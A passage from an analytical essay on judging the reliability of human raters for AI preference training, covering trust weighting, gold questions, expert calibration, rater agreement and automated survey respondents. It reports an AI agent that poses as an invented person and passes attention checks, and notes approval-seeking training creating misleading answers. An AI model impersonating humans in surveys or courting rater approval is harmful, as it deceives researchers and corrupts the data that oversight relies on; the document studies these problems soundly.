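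Deciding which raters are similar is difficult. Recruits who did the same task for the same pay under the same instructions are a sensible choice. Age or nationality may be a much poorer guide. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) examines how people in the PRISM dataset use a rating scale, since some give high scores to everything and others use only the middle. Of six characteristics, including age, education and region, only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in people's baseline scores. This result concerns how people use a scale, not how often they are right, but it is a reason not to guess a rater's habits from demographic data.

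Published reliability estimates need careful interpretation before a developer uses them as starting values for new raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimated the reliability of 227 raters who compared pairs of answers. The average was 0.646, on a scale where someone who chose at random between "A", "B" and "tie" would score about 0.33. A developer can't read this figure as the chance that a rater is right, because the method infers the right answers from the ratings themselves. The very low scores came mainly from people who had rated only a few items, so a bad early score may show little more than that the rater is new.

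To use records, a developer has to know which ratings came from the same person. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference data available for analysis doesn't reliably identify raters. Huang and colleagues had this problem with their second dataset and had to use each rating's place in the list as a stand-in for the rater. A developer can avoid the problem by giving each rater a permanent number, which needn't reveal the rater's name.

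### Three policies for a new rater

A developer can give a new rater's choices full weight at once, give them no weight until it has tested the rater, or give them partial weight based on the group's average. Developers usually give full weight. Huang and colleagues observe that most training methods treat all preferences as equally informative, whoever gave them.

With partial weight, the developer would record "80 per cent B" instead of "B" when a rater with a starting trust of 0.6 picks B. If the reward model currently scores A and B equally, it predicts a 50 per cent chance of B. Training adjusts the model in proportion to the gap between the recorded figure and the prediction, which is now 30 points instead of 50. The new rater's choice therefore has three-fifths of the usual effect at first, matching the trust of 0.6.

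This comparison of the policies uses three hypothetical new raters, who each make 1,000 choices before the developer learns what they are like. The honest one is right 90 per cent of the time, the careless one clicks at random, and the hostile one always picks the worse answer.

| Policy | Honest rater | Careless rater | Hostile rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 100 mistakes at full force | About 500 mistakes at full force | 1,000 mistakes at full force |
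| No weight until tested | 900 correct choices go unused | No mistakes enter training, but the developer has paid for useless work | No mistakes enter training before the test |
| Partial weight | 900 correct choices count for less than they should | About 500 mistakes at reduced force | 1,000 mistakes at reduced force |

A careless rater does less damage than the number of mistakes suggests, because random errors shrink the gaps between scores but don't usually reverse them. A hostile rater's errors all shift scores in the wrong direction, and giving that rater partial weight only makes the shift smaller. Partial weight may be enough if hostile raters are rare and scattered among honest ones, but not if several of them rate the same small topic, such as doses for children. Withholding all weight until a rater has been tested keeps hostile raters out for longer, but they can behave well during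 the test and start sabotaging afterwards.

Non-reductionists support giving an unknown rater **full weight**, unless they count payment by the item and clicks without explanation as reasons to doubt the rater. This goes further than most ordinary trust, since someone who believes a stranger's directions would rarely treat them as certain.

**No weight until tested** fits Elizabeth Fricker's local reductionism. It is the right policy for medicine doses, where one bad rating could contribute to serious harm and a pharmacist can test the rater. In the brother case, there may be no such test. The developer would then have to do without the ratings or test newcomers by whether they agree with the designers, which would repeat the treatment of Ana and Ben.

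**Partial weight** suits a reductionist who accepts evidence about a group. The developer treats the rater's reliability as a hypothesis to test, as Shogenji does, and takes its starting probability from the group's record. Fricker could object that an average doesn't show whether this rater is any good. That objection would be strong if the developer believed the rater outright, but it is weaker if the developer is only 80 per cent confident, because the remaining 20 per cent reflects its ignorance of this particular rater.

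The developer should then replace the average with the rater's own record as evidence arrives. A standard formula, which Raj applies to scale use, says how quickly:

weight on the rater's own record = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² measures how much raters differ in their true accuracy, and V measures the uncertainty in this rater's own record. Suppose raters average 80 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The weight on a rater's own record is then about 0.2 after four checked answers, 0.5 after 16 and 0.8 after 64. If a rater gets two of the first four right, the developer should estimate their accuracy at 74 per cent rather than the raw 50 per cent. If they are still at 50 per cent after 64 answers, the estimate should be 56 per cent.

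Raj's results suggest that pulling each rater's estimate towards the average works reasonably well for predicting people's scores. Among 1,394 people in PRISM, this method reduced the typical prediction error by 8.6 per cent compared with treating everyone alike. It made predictions slightly worse at about three ratings per person and began to help at five. Using only each person's own ratings took about 20 to do as well as treating everyone alike. However, the method made predictions worse for 28.1 per cent of people. Because it pulls those with few ratings furthest towards the average, Raj recommends a separate check on raters from minorities when unusual views matter to the decision.

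There is less evidence on whether weighting raters by reliability produces a better chatbot. Huang and colleagues weighted raters this way and also gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, one model's win rate rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent, while another's fell from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent. Their method also dropped many pairs as ties, so these changes can't be attributed to the weights alone, and they didn't test how to treat new raters.

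Partial weight is the best default for ordinary questions if the developer has a record of similar raters. The average for those raters should be based on answers that somebody could check, not on how often they pleased the designers. If it were based on pleasing the designers, the tenth rater, who recognised the manager's message as a possible step towards harassment, would start with a low score, and the formula would lower it each time she was right about something the designers had missed.

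## What passing gold questions shows

When a rater does well on gold questions, the developer infers that the rater's other judgments are good too. This inference is hard to justify because the developer could have answered the gold questions itself, but is using them to decide whether to trust the rater on questions it couldn't answer.

### How gold questions work

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews how crowdsourcing projects have used gold questions. Experts can write the questions, or a program can generate them, which makes a large supply affordable. A project needs many because raters start to recognise the questions if the same few are repeated. One rule of thumb, from research on tasks such as estimating prices, sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of judgments,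 so a rater who judges 900 items would answer about 30 gold questions.

Raters usually can't tell a gold question from an ordinary one. Some projects instead use visible gold questions, which let raters see immediately whether they were right. In one project, raters saw one visible gold question for every four ordinary ones. Those whose accuracy was too low got a warning, then lost access to the task if they didn't improve.

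Hettiachchi and colleagues had crowd workers draw a box around every face in a photograph. They tried several ways to improve the results, including bonuses and splitting up the work, and only visible gold questions helped. The best version made the boxes about 7 per cent more accurate. But workers also learn the developer's standard from visible gold questions. A worker who learns that they missed a face will look harder for faces, but a rater who is repeatedly told that the developer would have given different family advice may start giving the developer's opinions instead of their own.

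Developers can also tie pay to the score. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modelled a company that pays a bonus to raters who pass. If raters always worked equally hard, a few more gold questions would make the test much more accurate, and its errors would shrink exponentially. But a rater facing a more accurate test can afford to work only just hard enough to pass, and so stays near the pass mark, where luck still matters. With n gold questions, the variance in who gets the bonus then falls only in proportion to:

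1 / √(n log n)

By this formula, going from 25 gold questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of only about 2.4. Real raters may not know the pass mark or the number of gold questions, so they may not be able to adjust their effort as precisely as the model assumes. The model still gives a developer a reason not to assume that raters who pass are doing their best.

A developer can also test people before it hires them, as OpenAI did when it screened InstructGPT's raters for agreement with its own researchers. According to Coyne, the researchers also graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts. He finds a similar approach in a 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues, who made about 100 comparisons themselves and gave them to their raters to show what they wanted.

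### What a perfect score supports

A rater who gets ten gold questions out of ten right may be nearly always right, or may have been lucky. To see how much luck could explain, the developer can ask how inaccurate a rater could be and still have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. If p is the rater's accuracy, then:

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74

At 95 per cent confidence, ten out of ten therefore supports an accuracy of about 74 per cent or more on questions of that kind. The same calculation gives these figures for other numbers of questions:

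| Gold questions, all answered correctly | Lowest accuracy supported at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |

The calculation treats the gold questions as a random sample of some larger set, and the figures apply only to that set. It also concerns a single rater. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 recruits who each answer correctly 74 per cent of the time. About 49 of them will get ten out of ten, and the developer may mistake them for its best raters.

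A lower pass mark lets in more inaccurate raters and still excludes some accurate ones. With 20 two-option gold questions and a pass mark of 15, someone who clicks at random will pass only 2 per cent of the time. But a rater who is right 70 per cent of the time will pass 42 per cent of the time, and one who is right 80 per cent of the time will fail about 20 per cent of the time. Like repeated items, gold questions are much better for detecting random clicking than for ranking everyone else. A developer would need to ask two raters roughly 200 gold questions each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between one who is right 80 per cent of the time and one who is right 90 per cent of the time.

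### From easy questions to contested ones

Liu and colleagues think a gold question should look like the ordinary work and have a nearly certain answer. If thoughtful people split evenly over a question, the developer can't tell from one rater's answer whether that rater thought about it. One of their examples of an unsuitable question is a choice between two reasonable accounts of the history of the bed.

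They find suitable questions with a reward model. If P is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people prefer the first answer in a pair, its certainty about the pair is:

certainty = 2 × |P − 1/2|

Certainty is 0 when the model predicts an even split and 1 when it gives one outcome a probability of 1. The method keeps the pairs with the highest certainty, and human experts can then remove any that seem doubtful.

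To test the method, the researchers recruited 90 people through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. In one gold question, someone asked how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. One answer discouraged this, and the other explained how to do it. Half the participants saw the gold questions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers turned the gold questions into attention checks by adding a line saying which answer to pick. Participants who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay.

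| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

People who passed did better on the other pairs than people who failed, and the gap was larger for gold questions than for attention checks. With only 45 people in each half, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. One attention check was also a strange test of care, because in one version passing meant picking the answer that explained how to hurt the ex. Anyone who stuck to the job of choosing the safer answer would have failed.

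A more serious limitation is that the other seven pairs were easy too. The researchers used only pairs where a reward model gave a probability above 0.9 to the answer an earlier rater had preferred, and above 0.9999 for the gold questions. The experiment therefore shows that people who get very easy questions right also tend to get fairly easy ones right, but it didn't test questions like the brother case. Even the fairly easy pairs had problems. In one, a traveller wanted to smuggle weapons across a border. The first answer suggested places to hide them, while the second advised against smuggling but then said to pack all weapons in carry-on bags.

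Suppose that 90 of every 100 items have an obvious answer and the other ten are contested, like the brother case. A rater who always gets the obvious ones right and guesses on the rest will score perfectly on gold questions. That score would show that the rater read the answers, understood the instructions and shares some basic standards, all of which are necessary but not sufficient for judging the contested items well.

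Some evidence suggests that people and AI systems can do well on easy items but badly on harder ones. In the study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, workers' accuracy fell steadily as the number of faces in a photograph increased. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 paid raters to find errors in short advertisements for hotels. One of the attention checks praised a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River. Only 24 per cent of the raters passed the checks. The AI models Gemma3 and o3-mini also passed, but o3-mini then missed a large share of the errors in the ordinary advertisements, so a rater can pass such checks and still do the task badly.

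A developer also has the least use for ratings on very easy questions. If the reward model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999, one more correct rating changes the model very little. Ratings change it most on pairs where it was uncertain or wrong, and Liu and colleagues' method avoids choosing gold questions from the uncertain pairs.

A developer can learn more from gold questions of varying difficulty. Suppose raters get 99 per cent right on doses that any pharmacist would know, 93 per cent on doses that depend on the patient's weight, and 84 per cent on those that depend on the patient's other medicines. The developer could then cautiously predict somewhat less than 84 per cent for even harder cases. This won't work for the moral part of the brother case, because nobody has an undisputed answer to any question that hard.

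A failure on an easy question is much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose careful raters get such questions right 99 per cent of the time and random clickers 50 per cent of the time. A wrong answer multiplies the odds that the rater is clicking at random by 50, while a right answer only roughly halves them. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who failed still matched the expected answer on 81 per cent of the other pairs, so a single failure is a better reason to review someone's work than to discard it.

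### Testing experts on hard questions

Engineers and public health officials often need estimates that nobody can check in time, such as the chance that a volcano will erupt. Since the late 1980s, many of them have used a method by the mathematician Roger Cooke that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The method, also known as the Classical Model, works like this:

1. The organisers choose questions from the experts' own field. They know the true answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
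2. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50 per cent chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95 per cent chance that it is below the high one.
3. The organisers count how often the truth falls into each of the four resulting ranges. An expert whose ranges are accurate should find it there about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time, and the calibration score measures how well the results fit this pattern.
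4. A second score rewards experts for giving narrow ranges. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight, though experts with poor calibration may get no weight at all.

For one question in a US public health study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, and the true number was 200. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that combining the experts' full ranges gave a figure close to 200, whether or not the organisers weighted the experts by their scores. In this example, most of the improvement came from asking the experts how unsure they were, which a choice between A and B doesn't do.

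Experts don't always score well. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications of the method and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. But the test does seem to detect real knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early experiment in which teachers at a technical college scored significantly better than its students on technical questions.

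Colson and Cooke report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that weighting by score also beat equal weighting in all but one of 33 studies. But this comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, so it doesn't show how well they work on new questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* makes the same criticism of Cooke's earlier record, and adds that the earlier comparison used the score his weights were designed to reward.

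Cooke and colleagues have since run a fairer test on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80 per cent of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Weighting by score did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Its statistical accuracy was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, but its narrower ranges made up for this. The researchers also shuffled the answers at random among the experts on each panel. Experts differed much less on the shuffled panels than on the real ones, so luck alone can't explain why some people did better.

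*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) notes that the weights depend heavily on which test questions the organisers choose. It also notes that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, so reporting exactly what they believe doesn't always give experts their best expected score. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument that ten test questions are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

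The fairer test still doesn't cover the questions the organisers wanted answered. The questions Cooke and colleagues held back came from the same lists, and were there because someone could find out the answers. Colson and Cooke admit that true validation outside the test set is rarely possible. Someone who is good at estimating last year's Salmonella figures may be worse at estimating the effects of a new disease.

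Even so, a developer could learn from Cooke's method by asking hard questions from the right field, taking the correct answers from measurements instead of its own opinions, and letting raters say how sure they are. In the brother case, it might ask raters what share of people who lent money to a sibling got it back, and compare their answers with a good survey. This would test how much raters know about money in families, but not whether they are right about the user's promise.

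### Who writes the answer key

Cooke's organisers could get the right answer about ground beef from a laboratory. But for most questions about helpfulness or harm, somebody has to decide the right answer, and this creates a dilemma.

1. If the developer writes the answer key from its own values, a rater who passes has shown only that they judge as the developer does.
2. If other people write it, the developer is relying on their testimony, and needs a reason to trust them.
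3. So passing gives the developer no reason to think that a rater is right unless it already has a reason to trust whoever wrote the key.

The first premise comes from Coyne, who thinks that testing raters against the designers' own answers is a clear sign that the designers want raters to apply the designers' judgment to new cases. InstructGPT's screening suited that purpose, but passing it would have been poor evidence that a candidate knew what was helpful.

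A developer's answer key can also exclude the best raters. Suppose the developer has the wrong answer to two of its 20 gold questions, and the pass mark is 19. A rater who answers every question correctly scores 18 and fails, while one who makes only the developer's two mistakes scores 20 and passes.

Liu and colleagues use a reward model to write the key, but this doesn't avoid the dilemma. The reward model learned from earlier ratings, so the key reflects the judgments of earlier raters. If they all preferred confident answers to correct ones, the key may contain the same mistake, and a new rater who doesn't make it will lose marks.

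The dilemma doesn't apply to facts that the developer can check directly. For example, a developer that asks which of two programs will crash can run both. The answer doesn't depend on the developer's values or on what anyone says, so a rater who passes such questions has shown some ability to judge programs. The third step therefore fails for questions like this.

Gold questions can also reasonably rely on moral judgments that nearly everyone shares, such as that comforting a grieving child is better than mocking him. The designers don't need testimony to know this, and its agreement with their own values hardly makes it doubtful, although judgments shared by nearly everyone have sometimes been wrong. But a key made of such judgments contains only easy questions, so the developer still has to justify trusting the rater on contested ones.

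The third reply is that relying on testimony is harmless if the chain of testimony ends in something other than testimony. Suppose a pharmacist writes the answer key for questions about doses. She relies on a reference work, whose editors relied on reports of clinical trials, in which researchers measured the drug's effects on patients. Elizabeth Fricker would accept such a chain, though a strict reductionist would not.

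If a family counsellor writes the answer key for the brother case, some of her answers will rest on what she has seen families do. The rest will be her opinions about loyalty and promises, which nobody can independently check. The developer could separate the two by asking her which questions she would answer differently if she had seen families behave differently. Her answers to those questions would make a better key than her views on what the user owes his brother.

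A good survey can supply the key for gold questions about what most people prefer. Coyne advises against gold labels when raters stand for the population, and he is right about raters who speak for themselves. If a developer asks a random sample of Brazilians which answer they like, a woman who likes A isn't wrong just because the key says B, and removing her would spoil the sample. But a rater can be wrong about what most Brazilians like. If a good survey has found that 60 per cent of them prefer B, the developer can use B as the answer to a gold question about the majority's view. The survey relies on testimony, but only about people's own tastes, which even Fricker would accept by default.

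### Whether a person gave the answers

A developer that pays for human judgment also needs to know that a human supplied it. Attention checks used to give some assurance of this because simple programs tended to fail them, but AI systems can pass them. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person and keeps its answers consistent. According to the abstract reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the agent passed standard attention checks 99.8 per cent of the time in 6,000 trials. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* reports that Westwood wants survey companies to have to prove that their participants are real people.

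Westwood's result shows what an AI agent can do, but it doesn't measure how often people use one. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, a person who sends an AI agent to complete one survey, and an agent that runs its own account on a survey platform for a long time. An agent with its own account would have to build a believable history and pass the platform's identity checks, which Westwood didn't test. One of these five researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

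*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, also funded by Prolific, describes a survey of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The researchers detected automation in 11 to 16 per cent of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for crowd work, and in 1 per cent or less on every other platform. Most of the automated responses looked like the work of old-fashioned scripts. Differences in quality between the platforms' human respondents were several times more important than automation.

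Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the researchers invited Westwood to collaborate on the study and he declined. He objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome, and that nobody could verify the findings because the company hadn't let outside researchers use its detection tool. In the company's own pilot, the tool had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood's objection is a good reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

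In October, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published independent evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried out a set of detection tests on people in person, then used the best ones on seven platforms. The tests flagged 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person, 6 per cent of respondents on Prolific and 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate wasn't significantly different from the in-person rate, which supports the company's account of its own platform. But the rates on the other five platforms were between 8.6 and 19.6 per cent, well above the 1 per cent in the Prolific-funded study. Some of the flagged respondents may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text.

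These studies were about surveys, and the rates may be quite different among raters who work for data companies. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to that setting. It reports a survey of 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to be written by AI. About 19 of those 44, calculated from the survey's percentages, had used attention checks. The checks evidently didn't keep out all the AI text, although the survey can't show how much more there would have been without them. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI to answer the survey itself.

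Researchers who notice AI text usually recognize it by its style or by how quickly it arrives. A click on A or B has no style, so a developer that collects only clicks has even less evidence of whether a rater used AI.

To see how useful an attention check is here, suppose a developer has 10,000 accounts, 10 per cent of them automated. Automated accounts pass the check 99.8 per cent of the time, and people pass 95 per cent of the time.

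| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | 998 | 2 |
| People | 8,550 | 450 |
| All accounts | 9,548 | 452 |

Of the 9,548 accounts that pass, 998 are automated, so an account that passes has about a 10.5 per cent chance of being automated, up from 10 per cent before the check. If the developer closes every account that fails, it loses 450 people and removes only two automated accounts. More checks raise the automated share of the accounts that pass even further, to about 15 per cent if an account has to pass ten and each result is independent of the others.

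All the figures except the 99.8 per cent are invented, but the same thing will happen whenever automated accounts pass more often than people do. An attention check can still catch a tired or careless person, but passing one isn't evidence that the rater is a person.

How much it matters that an account is automated depends on what the developer wants to know. If the account gets 50 out of 50 hard questions about doses right, it may be a good source on doses, even though the developer has paid for a person. If the developer wants to know which answer people like, the account's choice is at best an AI's prediction of what people would prefer, not a person's own preference. The developer could have produced that prediction itself for less money.

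### Applying the four tests

The four tests for trusting a rater give different results for different checks. The table assumes that the rater has passed every question.

| Test | Attention checks | Gold questions on doses, with a key from a reference work | Gold questions on family advice, with the designers' own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there positive reasons? | Yes, that somebody or something followed the instruction | Yes, that the rater gets such doses right | Yes, that the rater judges such cases as the designers do |
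| Do they rest on something other than testimony? | Yes | Ultimately yes, through a chain that ends in clinical trials | Yes, but on the designers' own opinions |
| Do they concern this kind of judgment? | No | Yes, for doses of similar difficulty | Only for cases as clear as the gold questions |
| Has the developer answered the defeaters? | Only the worry about random clicking | Random clicking and ignorance of such doses | Random clicking, but not mistakes that the designers share |

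The pharmacist's questions do best because they test the ability the developer needs and have answers that somebody can check. The designers' questions on family advice do well only if the developer wants raters to judge as its designers would. If the developer wants to know which advice is right, any of these questions on which reasonable people disagree fails the third test.

None of the three checks removes the doubt about automation. A perfect score also doesn't show that the rater would choose the same answer in a contested case next week. If the rater has learned to recognise the gold questions, the score shows only how they work when they know someone is checking their answers.

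Like a specialist's record, even the questions about doses go out of date as training changes the chatbot's mistakes. The developer should have a pharmacist look for errors in answers that raters have recently approved, and turn those errors into new gold questions.

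## What agreement between raters shows

For many ratings, nobody can write an answer key, but a developer can still compare its raters with one another. If ten people who have never met all pick B in the brother case, the developer seems to have a stronger reason to believe B is the better advice than if only one person had picked it. How much stronger that reason is depends on why they agree.

### Measuring agreement

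Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, can be high even if neither rater is paying attention. Two people who, without reading any answers, each call 90 per cent of them harmless will agree on about 82 per cent by chance. They will both say "harmless" for about 81 per cent and both say "harmful" for about 1 per cent.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

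kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two raters always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. The table shows two pairs of raters who each judged 100 answers.

| | Pair who call 90% of answers harmless | Pair whose verdicts split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmless | 85 | 45 |
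| Both say harmful | 5 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The two raters with the lower kappa each call ten answers harmful, but only five of those answers are the same. Raw agreement doesn't show this disagreement. Kappa can also mislead, because it tends to fall when harmful answers are rare, even if the raters are just as careful.

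Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way but starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters and missing ratings, and it can count a small difference on a scale as less disagreement than a large one. For the two pairs in the table, alpha is about 0.45 and 0.80.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the study of hate speech on German TikTok, the specialist agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3 per cent of comments, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.73. Alpha among the crowd workers was between 0.43 and 0.49. Pairs of workers agreed on more than 90 per cent of comments on clear-cut topics, but on only 56 to 69 per cent on contested ones.

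### Why agreement can be evidence of truth

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority can be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose three raters judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three raters independently choose between two answers and each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Adding more raters makes the majority less accurate when each is right less than half the time, and more accurate when each is right more than half the time.

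| Number of raters | Majority right, if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | About 2% |

The philosopher C. I. Lewis made a related point in 1946. Suppose several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each could have invented any of a huge number of stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had all invented the same one. Lewis compares such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a very large number of marbles, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*.

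Two raters who choose between A and B at random will agree half the time. If a developer instead asks raters to mark the one false sentence in a 20-sentence answer, two who guess will mark the same sentence only one time in 20. Agreement on a specific mistake is therefore much better evidence that raters aren't guessing than agreement on A or B is.

### When a second yes adds something

The model for a rater nobody knows can show how much a second opinion is worth. In the earlier example, the designers thought a claim about brothers was 10 per cent likely, their trust in the rater was 0.6, and the rater's "yes" raised the claim to 0.31. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, give a formula for several equally reliable and independent sources who all report the same thing:

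P(claim is true, given n yeses) = h / (h + (1 − h)xⁿ)

Here h is the starting probability that the claim is true, and x is the chance that a rater says yes if the claim is false, divided by the chance that the rater says yes if it is true. With trust at 0.6, a rater says yes to 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, so x is 0.25. If h is 0.1, one yes raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.31, two to 0.64 and three to 0.88.

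Independent support also restores trust in the rater who said something surprising. The first yes lowered the designers' trust in that rater from 0.6 to 0.23. A second rater's yes raises it to 0.48, and a third raises it to 0.66. This partly solves the problem of Ben, who kept telling the designers things they didn't expect. They can put the same questions to other people who know such families, rather than having to choose between believing him and dismissing him.

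If the second rater only copied the first, they would have said yes whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 0.31. If the designers think there is an even chance that the second rater copied, the probability rises only to 0.40.

For agreement to count as evidence, each rater needs some credibility to begin with, as well as independence. People who click at random are as likely to say yes to a false claim as to a true one, so x equals 1 and the formula gives the starting probability however many of them agree. Lewis accepted that some initial credibility is needed. Laurence BonJour rejected this in 1985, arguing that enough agreement between independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports proofs by Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson that Lewis was right, given the usual definitions of independence and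 of having no credibility. Huemer later came to doubt those definitions, and Ted Poston argues that the result is an artefact of treating the question in terms of probability.

Widespread agreement between raters is unlikely to be luck, which is why BonJour's view is appealing. If 20 people click at random between two answers, the chance that they all choose the same one is about one in 500,000. A developer that sees such a result can be confident that something made the raters agree, but not that the chosen answer is better. They may have chosen it because it was on the right-hand side of the screen or had a more flattering first sentence.

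A reductionist can therefore use agreement to strengthen a reason for trusting raters, but needs some other reason to start with.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates both the right answers and each rater's accuracy from the ratings alone. It alternates between two calculations, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

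1. Using current estimates of the raters' accuracy, calculate how likely each possible answer to each item is to be the right one.
2. Using those probabilities, re-estimate how often each rater gives each verdict when a particular answer is right.

The computer can start from the majority's verdicts and repeat the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, so it can show, for instance, that one rater often calls harmless answers harmful but rarely does the reverse.

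It seems impossible to learn how accurate people are without knowing any right answers, but a simple case shows how it can work. Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions, each has a fixed accuracy p whichever answer is right, and their mistakes are independent. For any two raters:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Say raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of items, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs, and it follows that:

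(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and rater 1 is right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time. The three raters' accuracies are then either 90, 80 and 70 per cent or 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Both solutions produce the same pattern of agreement, so the ratings can't show which is correct. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes this point about the general method, which needs an outside assumption, such as that a particular rater is more likely to say yes when the true answer is yes. This is Lewis's condition of initial credibility.

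If the assumption is sound, using the estimates can improve on a simple vote. When the 90 per cent rater disagrees with the other two, that rater loses the vote two to one. But the first rater's judgment alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for their answer, and the other two raters' judgments together give odds of about 9.3 to 1 for theirs, so the two answers are almost equally likely.

The method fails badly if raters share a source of error. Suppose raters 1 and 2 always pick the longer answer, which is the better one 60 per cent of the time, while rater 3 reads carefully and is right 90 per cent of the time. Raters 1 and 2 agree on everything, and each agrees with rater 3 on 58 per cent of items. The same formula gives an estimated accuracy of 100 per cent for raters 1 and 2 and only 58 per cent for rater 3, so the developer would give the most weight to the two less accurate raters.

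*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes Dawid and Skene's model as a simplification of reality that has proved very useful. The model is most useful when each item has one right answer and raters make unrelated mistakes. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested it on two sets of safety ratings, where people can reasonably differ. The model treated legitimate minority views as incompetence and pushed the estimates towards "unsafe".

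### Why raters may agree without being right

Keeping raters from seeing one another's choices doesn't make their judgments independent in the sense that Condorcet and Lewis need. Judgments are independent in that sense if, once we know which answer is right, knowing one rater's choice doesn't help us predict another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts, or worked in the same heat and noise.

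Suppose that raters are right 75 per cent of the time on most items, but only 25 per cent of the time on the one item in ten that is misleading, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more expert. Their average accuracy is 70 per cent, as in Condorcet's example, but as raters are added, the majority's accuracy rises towards 90 per cent and no further. On the misleading items, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. The majority of three raters is right 16 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven only 3 per cent. A developer that trains its model to win approval may create more of these items.

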